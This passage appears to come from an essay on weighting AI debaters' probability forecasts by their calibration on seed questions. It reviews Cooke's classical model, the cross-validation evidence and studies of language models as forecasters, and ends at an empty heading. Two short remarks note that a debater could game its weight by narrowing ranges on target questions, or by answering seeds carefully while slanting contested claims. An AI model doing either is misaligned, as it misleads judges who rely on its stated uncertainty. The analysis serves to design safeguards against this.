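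The next table shows how B's weight would change if B had missed fewer answers. It keeps B's information score at 1.6, uses no cut-off, and splits the misses as evenly as possible between the two ends of B's ranges.

| True answers outside B's 90% ranges | B's calibration score | B's weight | Pooled chance of high vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.0001 | 0.03% | 30% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.014 | 4% | 32% |
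| 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.31 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 73% | 66% |

Three seed answers make the difference between almost ignoring B and mostly believing it. That is a lot of influence for so few answers, especially if some of the seeds are badly chosen. Cooke routinely checks for this by removing the seeds one at a time and recalculating. With ten seeds, he often sees the pool's own calibration score change by a factor of two or three. An analyst running a debate should do the same check and tell the judge if dropping one seed changes the pooled probability much.

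Even a reliable weight can mislead on a particular claim. B's score shows that its ranges are usually too narrow, but B may still be right about vacancy, perhaps because it has found out that the largest department store is about to leave. If vacancy rises above 12%, the weighted pool has a worse Brier score than the equal-weight pool, 0.49 against 0.20. If it does not, the weighted pool has the better score, 0.09 against 0.30. On average, the weighted pool does better as long as the true chance is below 42.5%, the midpoint between the two pools' forecasts of 30% and 55%. Most of the evidence on whether weighting usually does better than equal weighting comes from human panels.

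### Global and item weights

These are global weights, so each debater has the same weight on every question. Item weights use the information score for each question instead of the average, so a debater can have more influence where it gives narrow ranges and less where it gives wide ones.

The choice between global and item weights makes no difference to B, whose calibration score is 0.0001, but it would if B were as well calibrated as A. B's global weight would then be 73%. On the shop takings question, however, A would get 70% of the item weight because A's information score was 0.53 and B's was 0.23.

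Item weights work only if experts can tell which questions they know less about. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights improve as experts get more training. In 74 studies that Hanea and Nane rescored, item weights made the optimised pool more informative 57% of the time but better calibrated only 21%.

Item-specific weights are also riskier in a debate. A debater could gain influence over a target question by narrowing its range for that question, without hurting its calibration score, which depends only on the seed questions. Global weights remove this incentive, so they are the safer choice until someone has tested item-specific weights on debaters.

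### Other ways to use the scores

With equal weights, the judge does not depend on ten seed answers, but B could move the pool by ten points just by saying 100% instead of 80%.

A compromise is to give each debater a minimum weight. With a floor of 20%, the pooled chance of high vacancy is 40%. The floor matters most when the debater with more weight is overconfident. If A had given 1% instead of 30%, the pooled chance would be about 1% without a floor and 17% with one. However, a debater on the floor keeps its 20% even if its seed answers get worse, which weakens its incentive to answer them carefully.

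The analyst could also show the judge both sets of probabilities and both scores without pooling them. Some specialists in elicitation, among them Granger Morgan, argue against combining experts' distributions unless policy requires it. A judge who sees 30% and 80% side by side knows there is a serious disagreement, and can give B credit for a good argument about the department store. But the judge has to decide how much a calibration score of 0.0001 should count, and may do so in favour of the side it already preferred. It would help to give the scores as counts, telling the judge that eight of the ten true answers fell inside A's ranges and three inside B's.

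Adding forecasters who take no side in the debate addresses the problem more directly. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, mentions guidance that a panel should have at least four experts and preferably six. de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed one expert at a time from the panels in 49 studies and found that the pool's calibration score generally changed less when the panel was larger. With 21 or more experts, removing one barely affected the performance-weighted pools. The smallest panel had four experts, so the results are not direct evidence about panels of two.

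Suppose three forecasters score as well as A and put the chance of high vacancy at 40%, 45% and 50%. A and the three forecasters each get about a quarter of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 41%. Removing A would raise it to 45%, whereas removing A from a pool of only A and B would raise it from 30% to 80%. B still has almost no weight of its own, but if the forecasters read the debate before answering, a good argument from B can change the pooled estimate by changing theirs. The forecasters would have to answer the same seed questions as the debaters, and they should be different models, not copies of one.

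### Averaging distributions or quantiles

A quicker way to combine the debaters' answers is to average their quantiles, so the pooled 5% quantile is the average of the two 5% quantiles, and likewise for the others. When the debaters disagree, this gives very different results from the slower method.

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles* gives an invented example in which two experts estimate the chance that a dike will fail in severe conditions. One expert's quantiles are 2%, 5% and 10%, and the other's are 75%, 85% and 90%. Averaging their distributions equally gives quantiles of 2%, 46% and 90%, which is vague but reflects the disagreement. Averaging their quantiles gives 38.5%, 45% and 50%, a confident forecast of a result that both experts consider very unlikely.

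The methods also differ when one expert has most of the weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging distributions gives quantiles of 2%, 6% and 86%, so the upper quantile still reflects the second expert's warning. Averaging quantiles gives 9.3%, 13% and 18%, which no longer show that warning.

Cooke explains the difference with a formula. If two experts have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the equal average of their distributions has a variance of

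(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

The second term grows with the distance between the experts' estimates. Averaging quantiles adds no such term, and the variance of the combined distribution never exceeds the average of the two experts' variances, however much they disagree.

For shop takings, debater A gives a 2% chance of a fall of more than 20%, and debater B gives a 22% chance. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gives 12%, while averaging their quantiles gives about 4%. The second figure would falsely reassure a council worried about a collapse in trade.

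*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a sharper forecast, and can be better even when the averaged distribution is already overconfident. Taylor and Meng likewise see the linear pool's tendency to spread forecasts out as a weakness. This spreading is a problem if the individual forecasts are already wide enough.

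Human experts' forecasts are usually overconfident. In Cooke's comparison of 49 studies, averaging quantiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, compared with two for averaging distributions with equal weights and three for averaging them with performance weights. Cooke tested performance weighting on the same seeds used to set the weights, which favors it, but equal weighting had no such advantage. Unless AI debaters are much less overconfident than human experts, the analyst should average distributions.

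### What the judge receives

For each target question, the judge should get the pooled probability or distribution, each debater's own numbers, and the reasons behind them. For vacancy, the pooled chance is 30%, with A at 30% and B at 80%. The reasons should include B's even though B has almost no weight, just as Cooke's model keeps the reasoning of experts with zero weight. For quantities, the judge should see the shape of the pooled distribution as well as its median, because the median can fall in a gap between the debaters' estimates, as it did with the dike.

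The analyst should add the equal-weight result as a check and make no recommendation about the ban. The councillor who supports the ban only if the chance of high vacancy is below 50% would vote for it at 30% and against it at 55%, so she needs to know that her vote depends on the weights.

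## Does weighting by past performance improve judgments?

Almost all the evidence on whether performance weighting improves judgments is about human experts, and most of it comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him.

Experts often do badly on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, looked at 49 panels from 2006 to 2019, in which 516 experts answered questions from their own fields, such as volcanoes, airport safety and invasive carp. Only 133 had a calibration score of at least 0.05, whereas roughly 490 would have if all 516 had been perfectly calibrated. The best score in a panel was generally at least 10,000 times the worst, and most panels had one or two experts who scored at least 0.05. So there is usually a well-calibrated expert to identify, but it is less clear that ten or so seed questions are enough to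 do it.

### Testing the weights on fresh questions

The easiest test is to score the weighted pool on the same seed questions that set the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 panels, and performance weights passed this test in all but one. This shows little, because the analyst chose the cut-off to make the pool score well on those same questions. A better test would use the target questions, but their answers are rarely known in time.

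Cross-validation tests performance weights on seed questions that were not used to set them. With ten seeds, the analyst sets the weights using eight, pools the experts' answers to the other two with those weights, and scores the pool on those two. The analyst repeats this for all 45 ways to choose the eight, averages the scores, and scores the equal-weight pool on the same pairs of questions. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seeds to set the weights because weights based on fewer seeds are less stable. But with ten seeds, that leaves only two questions for measuring a pool's calibration, so the result for any one panel is noisy.

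Performance weights had the higher combined score, calibration times information, in 26 of the 33 panels. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in at least 42 panels would be about two in ten million.

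Performance weighting has a smaller advantage on questions that were not used to set the weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the combined score with performance weights was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight score on the seed questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on fresh ones. The ratio on fresh questions also varied widely. It was more than 7 in a study of errors by flight crews and less than 0.5 in a study of surgical procedures.

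### What a judge gains and loses

On fresh questions in the 49 panels, performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). They still had a higher combined score because their pools were more informative, about twice as informative in Colson and Cooke's 33 panels.

Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest and point out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. With only two test questions, as in more than half of these panels, the average would be about 0.56. On such a test, a pool would average 0.54 if its 90% ranges contained about 88% of the answers, and 0.43 if they contained about 74%, assuming that misses fall equally above and below the ranges and the medians are not biased. These estimates are rough because other panels had longer tests, but they suggest that the performance-weighted ranges may miss about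 twice as many answers.

Using seed questions helps identify experts whose ranges are narrower but still fairly well calibrated. Giving all the weight to an expert chosen at random would also narrow the pool's ranges, but it would make the pool's calibration much worse, because about three quarters of experts fail the calibration test.

On this evidence, a judge who cares mostly about calibration should prefer equal weights, at least for a panel. In the car-ban debate, equal weights give a 90% range for shop takings from a fall of 24% to a rise of 5%. Performance weights give almost exactly debater A's range, from a fall of 10% to a rise of 6%. The wider range is safer for a council that fears an unexpected collapse in trade. But a council that would take such a wide range as a reason never to try anything may prefer the narrower one and accept being surprised more often.

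The equal-weight figure of 0.54 comes from panels of four to 21 experts, whose errors partly cancel. The errors of two debaters, one of them badly calibrated, would cancel much less. Equal weights have also done worse on older panels. Cooke took 13 panels from before 2006, split each one's seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. In those 26 comparisons, performance weights had the better calibration score 13 times and the worse one seven times.

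The advantage of performance weights also depends on how well calibrated the best expert is. In the 49 panels, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below. The analyst can check this score before deciding how to pool the judgments. Debater A's score of 0.83 is one reason to use performance weights in the car-ban debate.

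### Shuffling the experts

An expert might get a good seed score by luck, because they had a good day or a particular question happened to suit them. Cooke and colleagues use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the idea that all differences between experts arise this way. They tested it by shuffling the answers.

Shuffling experts' answers can test whether the experts differ by more than luck. With a panel of 15 experts and ten seed questions, a computer randomly assigns the 15 answers to each question to 15 invented experts, one answer each. Each invented expert ends up with ten answers, mostly from different people. Repeating this produces many shuffled panels. If the real experts differ only by luck, their panel should look much like the shuffled ones. If one of them is consistently good, shuffling scatters her answers, and few shuffled panels will contain anyone as good.

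Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its shuffled versions in 42 cases, compared with the 24 or 25 expected by luck, and above their 95th percentile in 20 cases, compared with an expected two or three. The best score in each panel and the spread of scores were also evidence against luck alone. Depending on the measure, the probability of such results under pure luck was between about three in a million and three in a trillion.

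This is good evidence that experts in most panels differ. An analyst can believe this and still weight them equally, if they think ten seed questions measure the differences too crudely to be useful. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that equal weights imply the random expert hypothesis, and that rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting equal weights.

The test also does not show how the experts differ. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) provides a clue from 40 panels with at least ten experts each. Differences between experts explained only 8% of the variation in where the true answers fell in the experts' distributions, while differences between questions explained 40%. But when Cooke looked only at whether the answer fell inside an expert's 90% range, differences between experts explained more than differences between questions did.

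So the lasting difference between experts may be mostly in how well the width of their ranges matches their knowledge, and less in how good their best guesses are. This would help explain why a handful of seed questions can be useful. Ten answers are enough to show that an expert habitually gives ranges that are far too narrow, but probably not enough to show that an expert understands high streets slightly better than others do.

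### The case for equal weights

In 2008, Robert Clemen first raised the question of whether performance weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the missing one. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 panels, and chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five.

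Cooke checked half of Clemen's results and found them correct, but objected to the method, which removes a seed question and then tests the pooled judgment on it. Removing the question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, because that answer no longer counts against them. Those experts then have more influence on the pooled answer to the question they got wrong.

Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives every toss an 80% chance of heads, and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave these results, the two weights are equal and the pooled forecast gives heads a 50% chance. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, so the pool gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head likewise leaves the missing head with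 32%. When each toss is predicted this way from the other nine, the ten results together get about 1% of the probability that the original pool gave them.

Cooke is right about this bias. Removing two seeds at a time causes a weaker form of it, so his own cross-validation may understate the benefit of performance weights. But the coin also illustrates Clemen's worry. After ten tosses of a fair coin, there is about a three in four chance that luck alone would give one of these experts at least 16 times the other's weight. A pool with such lopsided weights would do worse on new tosses than one with equal weights.

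Other researchers have repeated the exercise with different splits of the seed questions. The largest older test, by Justin Eggstaff and co-authors, used every possible split.

| Test | Panels | How the seeds were divided | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One removed at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | 13 | Two halves, each predicting the other | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and co-authors | 62 | Every possible division | 45 of 62 |
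| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 42 of 49 |

These tests overlap, since the 49 panels include all 33 of Colson and Cooke's and the older tests share a database. Cooke also overstated one result by giving the chance of 20 or more wins in 26 as 0.0012. The correct figure is 0.0047; 0.0012 is the chance of 21 or more. Even so, the results all tend to favor performance weighting. Clemen was right to be suspicious of in-sample results, but his doubt about whether any advantage survives on fresh questions now looks mistaken.

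Bolger and Rowe (2015) objected more broadly in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. They argued that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that they had ignored a large body of public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered in the title of their rejoinder that only experimental evidence would decide the matter.

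The later shuffling test is a good answer to the claim that nobody can measure stable differences between experts. Ten seed questions can separate an expert whose ranges contain eight of the answers from one whose ranges contain three, like the two debaters in the car-ban example, but not two experts who are nearly equal. Bolger and Rowe are still right to ask for experiments, because the panels come from real consulting work, where the analysts chose whatever seeds they could find. Learning how many seeds are enough, or how closely they must resemble the targets, would require varying both deliberately.

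A third objection is that simple averages are hard to beat. Robert Winkler and co-authors, among others, have questioned whether performance weights are superior. Averaging lets errors cancel and needs no seed questions. If two experts are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error. A scheme that puts all the weight on one of them because of a lucky seed score loses this gain.

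Accuracy also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' medians or their whole distributions. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across the 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of equal-weight pools of distributions and 1.65 times that of performance-weighted pools. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions. Weighting reduced the error by only about a further 12%, measured on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

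In his 2025 paper, Cooke disputes the idea that large crowds are wise. Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking an expert at random, and the average percentage error tended to be higher in larger panels. He advises looking for better experts rather than larger panels. However, a few very large errors dominate his averages, including one forecast that was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. Larger panels also tended to have better calibrated members. The paper is a good argument against averaging medians, but only a weak one against averaging distributions with equal weights.

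### Tests by other research groups

Cooke developed the method and is an author of most of the favourable tests, which is a reason for caution, though he has published the data so that others can check the results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng did so twice. Performance weights were significantly better in their first analysis, of 28 panels, but not in their second, of 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng removed one seed question at a time, and that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from the standard software's. The first objection is fair, and the second is a good reason for someone else to repeat the analysis.

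In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested the classical model on new data. They asked 58 people in eight groups 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey of a particular reef would find. The participants followed the IDEA protocol by email.

In Hemming and colleagues' study, the typical group's calibration score was 0.36 with both equal weights and optimised performance weights. Its information score rose from 1.14 to around 1.6 with performance weights, which raised the combined score. As in Cooke's panels, the gain came from narrower ranges, but Hemming and colleagues scored the pools on the same 13 questions they used to set the weights. They found a modest improvement and warn that it isn't guaranteed in other cases.

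The study by Hemming and colleagues also shows how fragile the scores can be. The true answer to two questions was zero, which the software would not accept as a quantile, so it counted some experts as wrong when they had in effect given the right answer. When the researchers changed the two true answers from zero to 0.000011, the typical calibration score rose above 0.53 for every method except averaging quantiles. The same problem could arise if an analyst uses counts that may be zero, such as deaths on a small street, as seed questions.

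### The classical model against SHELF

Only one of these studies compares performance weighting with a group that reaches a shared answer through discussion. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) worked with three specialists in motor neurone disease who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test. Each specialist first answered ten seed questions alone. The three then met and agreed on a distribution for each question using SHELF.

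The classical model gave the first expert no weight and split the weight almost equally between the other two. Williams and colleagues scored the model by removing one seed at a time, which puts it at a disadvantage. In the table, lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the third.

| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
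| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores that use the whole distribution, and the classical model had the most accurate medians. Williams and colleagues cautiously favour SHELF when the experts can find time to meet.

With three experts and ten questions, the differences could easily be chance. The scores also depend on the units of each question, so a question with large numbers can dominate the squared errors. A more basic problem is that the two methods started from different answers. The classical model pooled what the experts had written on their own, when some of them were unsure what certain quantities meant, while SHELF used what they believed after a discussion in which the facilitators cleared this up. The study may therefore show the value of discussion more than the value of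 agreeing on an answer. Weighting answers that the experts had revised privately after the meeting would have separated the effect of discussion from the effect of agreement.

This is the more useful comparison for a debate judge, because opposing debaters can discuss but have no reason to agree. If most of SHELF's advantage comes from discussion, the judge can let the debaters discuss and still weight the final probabilities by performance.

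### From seed questions to target questions

Performance weights can help the council only if experts who do well on some seeds also do well on others, and if doing well on seeds carries over to the target questions. Cross-validation and shuffling provide strong evidence for the first condition but none for the second, because both methods use only seeds.

Forecasting tournaments come closer, since they test people on questions that were still open when their earlier answers were scored. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues report on the tournament in which IDEA was tried out. From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best performers in a separate group without telling them why. This group beat the others each year, though not by a statistically significant margin. Only one year had enough data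 to try Cooke's weights within the top group. The weights improved its forecasts slightly, but again not significantly.

The Good Judgment Project, a much larger team in the same tournament, won after using past performance to select about 2% of its more than 3,000 forecasters. Colson and Cooke reasonably count this as support for performance weighting. But each year's questions were much like the previous year's, so the tournament shows that skill lasts over time on similar questions. The seed and target questions in an expert study can be much less alike.

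Hemming and colleagues say it would be useful to know how distant seed questions can be from the target questions before scores on the seed questions stop being informative. They also found it hard to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef that would have answers within three to six months, although scientists monitor the reef closely. Analysts who have the same difficulty will be tempted to use whatever data they can get.

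In the car-ban debate, the seeds are about other towns and past years, while the targets are about this town and next year. A habit of giving narrow ranges would probably carry over from the seeds to the targets, but knowledge of how shoppers in those other towns behaved might not. These targets will have answers within two years, unlike the targets in many expert studies. Researchers could run a few dozen debates about measures that councils are about to adopt, record the pools under both kinds of weights, and score them when the figures come in.

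## Seed questions and test results for language models

Seed questions test a human expert's judgment because she is unlikely to remember the answers, but a language model might remember them. If a town that banned cars published a survey of its shops in 2024, a debater's training data may include the survey if they run to 2025. The debater's range for that town's shop revenue would then be narrow and correct, but this would be poor evidence of how accurate its forecast is for a town that has not yet banned cars.

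### Questions whose answers the debater has not read

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of yes-or-no statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could search the web. Every model with enough older questions to compare was more accurate on events from before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the right answer on 70% of questions about events before its cutoff and 44% of later ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%.

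Old questions also distorted the comparison between models. On the original 208 questions, the pooled forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten large ones. On 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Some of this change is probably noise, because 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably. But an analyst who used the old questions as seeds would have given some models extra weight for outcomes they had read about in training.

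The analyst needs seed questions whose answers the debater cannot have seen, because telling a debater to ignore what it knows is not enough. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and co-authors, who found that models told to forget later events did not behave like models that had never learned of them.

Seed questions can come from unpublished figures. For the car ban, a payment-card company might supply shop takings from towns that have never published them. The analyst should keep these answers private after scoring, because a developer may train the next model on anything public. Figures published after the training cutoff also work, but only until the next model comes out, and only if the debater cannot look them up.

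A debater with web access could find many of the answers to the seed questions. If the analyst blocks the web for seed questions but allows it for target questions, the score describes a system with less information than the one in the debate. It is better to give both debaters the same fixed set of documents for each seed, all from before the answer appeared, and a similar set for each target. Someone has to check the documents, because a page dated 2025 may include an update from 2026.

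Language models can't have read the answers to questions about events that haven't happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on such questions, using the tournament's 104 matches. In the car-ban debate, the analyst could ask for the average level of nitrogen dioxide in 50 other cities over the next two weeks, and score the answers before the council votes. But pollution over two weeks depends mostly on the weather, and the target question is about a year of changed traffic. Seeds about takings after a street closure would match the targets much better, but new ones take a year to resolve. Seeds with unpublished answers therefore seem best for takings, and the analyst can use short forecasts to check whether a debater's ranges are habitually too narrow.

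The analyst can also test for leaks. Lorenz and Fritz asked their models to recall AI agents' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark without supporting evidence. GPT-5.1's recalled figures were off by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 when it estimated them from evidence about other agents. For Claude Opus 4.1, the errors were 13.4 and 4.9 points. When Lorenz and Fritz kept only results published after each model's cutoff, the estimation errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memory therefore explains little of the models' accuracy. Both checks are easy enough to run on every set of seeds.

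### When a debater can answer a thousand seeds

Few human experts will answer more than 20 seed questions, but a language model can answer thousands. This should make its calibration easier to measure, but it causes a problem for Cooke's calibration score, which is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. No real expert is perfectly calibrated, so with enough seed questions everyone's score approaches zero.

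Suppose 7% of the true answers fall below a debater's ranges, 43% fall in each of the two middle intervals, and 7% fall above, so its 90% ranges contain 86% of the answers. With ten seeds, the test statistic is 0.16 and the calibration score is 0.98. (Ten answers cannot split in exactly these shares, but the formula can still be applied.) With 1,000 seeds, the statistic is 16.0 and the score is 0.001, low enough to exclude the debater under any usual cut-off. The fault is small, though, and if the debater's errors follow a normal curve, making its ranges about 11% wider would correct it.

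The next table compares this debater with a slightly better one, whose ranges miss 12% of the answers, split evenly between the two ends.

| Number of seeds in the formula | Score if 12% of answers fall outside | Score if 14% fall outside | Ratio of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.001 | about 210 |

The two debaters differ by two answers in every hundred. If they are equally informative, the better one gets half the weight in the first row and more than 99% in the last.

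One remedy is to work out the shares from all 1,000 answers but calculate the score as if there were only, say, ten seeds. This smaller number is the effective *N*. The extra seeds still make the shares far more reliable. The choice of effective *N* doesn't change how the debaters rank on calibration.

The score is then no longer a true p-value, and the effective *N* determines how quickly weight falls as calibration gets worse. An effective *N* of 10 may be too lenient. A debater whose ranges miss 30% of the answers, with half of those answers above the range and half below, scores 0.38 and passes a cut-off of 0.05. With an effective *N* of 30, it scores 0.03 and fails. The analyst should decide in advance how badly calibrated a debater must be before the judge ignores its numbers, and choose the effective *N* to match.

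The alternative is to report the size of the miscalibration. The analyst could tell the judge that 86% of the answers fell inside the debater's 90% ranges, with a margin of error of about two points, which is easier to understand than a calibration score. The analyst could also correct for the miscalibration by widening the debater's ranges for the target questions by 11%. Ten seeds would be too few to justify such a small adjustment.

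Lorenz and Fritz's results show how a significance test can mislead. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions of similar size and averages the gap between the predicted and observed rates. GPT-5.1's error was 4.1 points on a benchmark with 40 tasks and 2.6 points on one with 1,507. The larger error was within the range expected by chance, but the smaller one was far outside it, because a perfectly calibrated panel would usually have stayed below 0.6 points on so many tasks. An analyst who looked only at p-values would think GPT-5.1 was better calibrated on the benchmark where its error was larger.

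The answers to a thousand questions are also rarely independent. Suppose the analyst asks 20 questions about each of 50 towns, and the debater's misses within a town have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 answers then give about as much information on its miss rate as 95 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from two percentage points to seven.

### Zheng and Zhang's test of performance weights

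Zheng and Zhang's test seems to be the closest anyone has come to trying Cooke's approach on language models. It used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Zheng and Zhang randomly chose a fifth of each subject's questions as seeds and averaged the results over five such splits.

They call their method Cooke weighting, although it uses the average logarithmic score in place of Cooke's two scores. For each subject, they take the exponential of each model's average score and scale the results so that the weights add up to 1. This spreads the weight much more evenly than Cooke's formula, which left debater B with almost none. At the seven models' average scores on MMLU-Pro, the best model would get about 24% of the weight and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% each under equal weights.

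The table gives MMLU-Pro results for a panel of seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and four weaker models. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Logarithmic score | Wrong with over 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 87.97% | 0.601 | 3.29% |
| Log-score weights for each subject | 87.78% | 0.558 | 1.82% |
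| One log-score weight per model | 86.99% | 0.583 | 1.79% |
| Weights from the share of right answers | 85.30% | 0.613 | 1.82% |
| Majority vote | 84.22% | 0.645 | 4.97% |
| Equal weights | 83.81% | 0.636 | 1.76% |

Weighting recovered nearly all the accuracy that equal averaging lost by including weaker models. The weighted pool was not more accurate than the best model, which an analyst could have identified from the seed questions and used alone, but it had a better logarithmic score than Claude and made fewer confident mistakes. Weights based on log scores also worked better than weights based on the share of right answers, so the models' stated probabilities contained useful information about which models to trust.

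Zheng and Zhang then added artificial bad experts to the panels. Some gave random probabilities, some were confidently wrong, and some always chose the same option. As more were added, majority voting got much worse and equal averaging declined steadily. Log-score weighting was affected least because the bad experts had also done poorly on the seed questions. These artificial experts behaved the same way on every question, whereas a debater might answer seed questions carefully and slant its answers to contested claims.

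Another panel shows why seeds must come from the same field as the targets. It combined three real models with five artificial specialists, each very accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere. On business questions, equal weights gave 97.9% accuracy and subject-specific weights gave 100%. A single weight for each expert, based on all subjects, did worse than equal weights, at 88.4%, because it penalised the business specialist for mistakes in other fields.

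However, subject-specific weights need more seeds. With five seeds per subject, their accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 85.85%, lower than the 86.52% from a single weight per model. With 50 seeds per subject, subject-specific weights reached 87.42% and the single weight 86.78%. An analyst with only a few seeds on shop takings might therefore do better by combining them with the seeds on vacancy and pollution.

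These experiments are a favourable case for performance weights. The seeds and targets were random samples from the same exam, so they matched about as closely as possible. Both exams were public before the models were released, so the models may have seen some of the answers. The models did not debate or argue an assigned side, and every question had a short list of possible answers, unlike a question about how far takings fell.

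### Simulated expert panels

Researchers in risk assessment have begun to ask language models for the kinds of estimates that NUREG-1150 obtained from engineers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) studied how much AI could help criminals. Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to answer questions about ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in five roles, each with a different professional background.

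The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the researchers combined the answers, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

The five roles also agreed with one another more closely than the nine experts did. The experts' distributions developed longer tails when the questions moved on to AI systems more capable than any that existed, but the model's did not. This difference would matter to a council worried about a collapse in trade, because the tail gives the probability of an extreme loss.

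Nobody knows the true answers, so the model may have been closer to the truth than the experts. But the difference between its probability and quantity estimates suggests that a model could answer yes-or-no seed questions well and still give poor ranges for shop takings. Seed questions should therefore match the target questions in answer format as well as subject.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated this study and two others with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one of the others, two panels of human experts had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6, so agreement with human experts is a loose test of the models' estimates here.

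The third study was about melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, the human experts' median was 120 millimetres of sea-level rise and both models' medians were about 65, although the published study could have been in the models' training data. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, the models' medians were closest to the experts' on questions near a known baseline and furthest from them on long extrapolations. Seed questions should therefore also cover changes as large and as far in the future as those in the target questions.

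Giving the same model different roles added little variety to its answers. In the ransomware study, answers from five roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 after a summary of everyone's answers. Answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round answers and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of a panel's final answers.

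One question in that study shows how such a panel can agree on a mistake. It asked for the average ransom, and the background sheet gave $550,000 for victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts assumed the question meant victims who pay. Four of the five roles on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The fifth Opus role interpreted the question as the humans had and answered $575,000, but then treated its answer as an outlier because the others were much lower, and cut it to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every role on both models started within 6% of $550,000.

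*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes calibration against known answers as a key unresolved problem for simulated experts. It also warns of circularity when AI models estimate the risks of AI models. That circularity would be a problem in a debate about whether a new model is safe to release, but not in one about parking.

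### How well calibrated the models are

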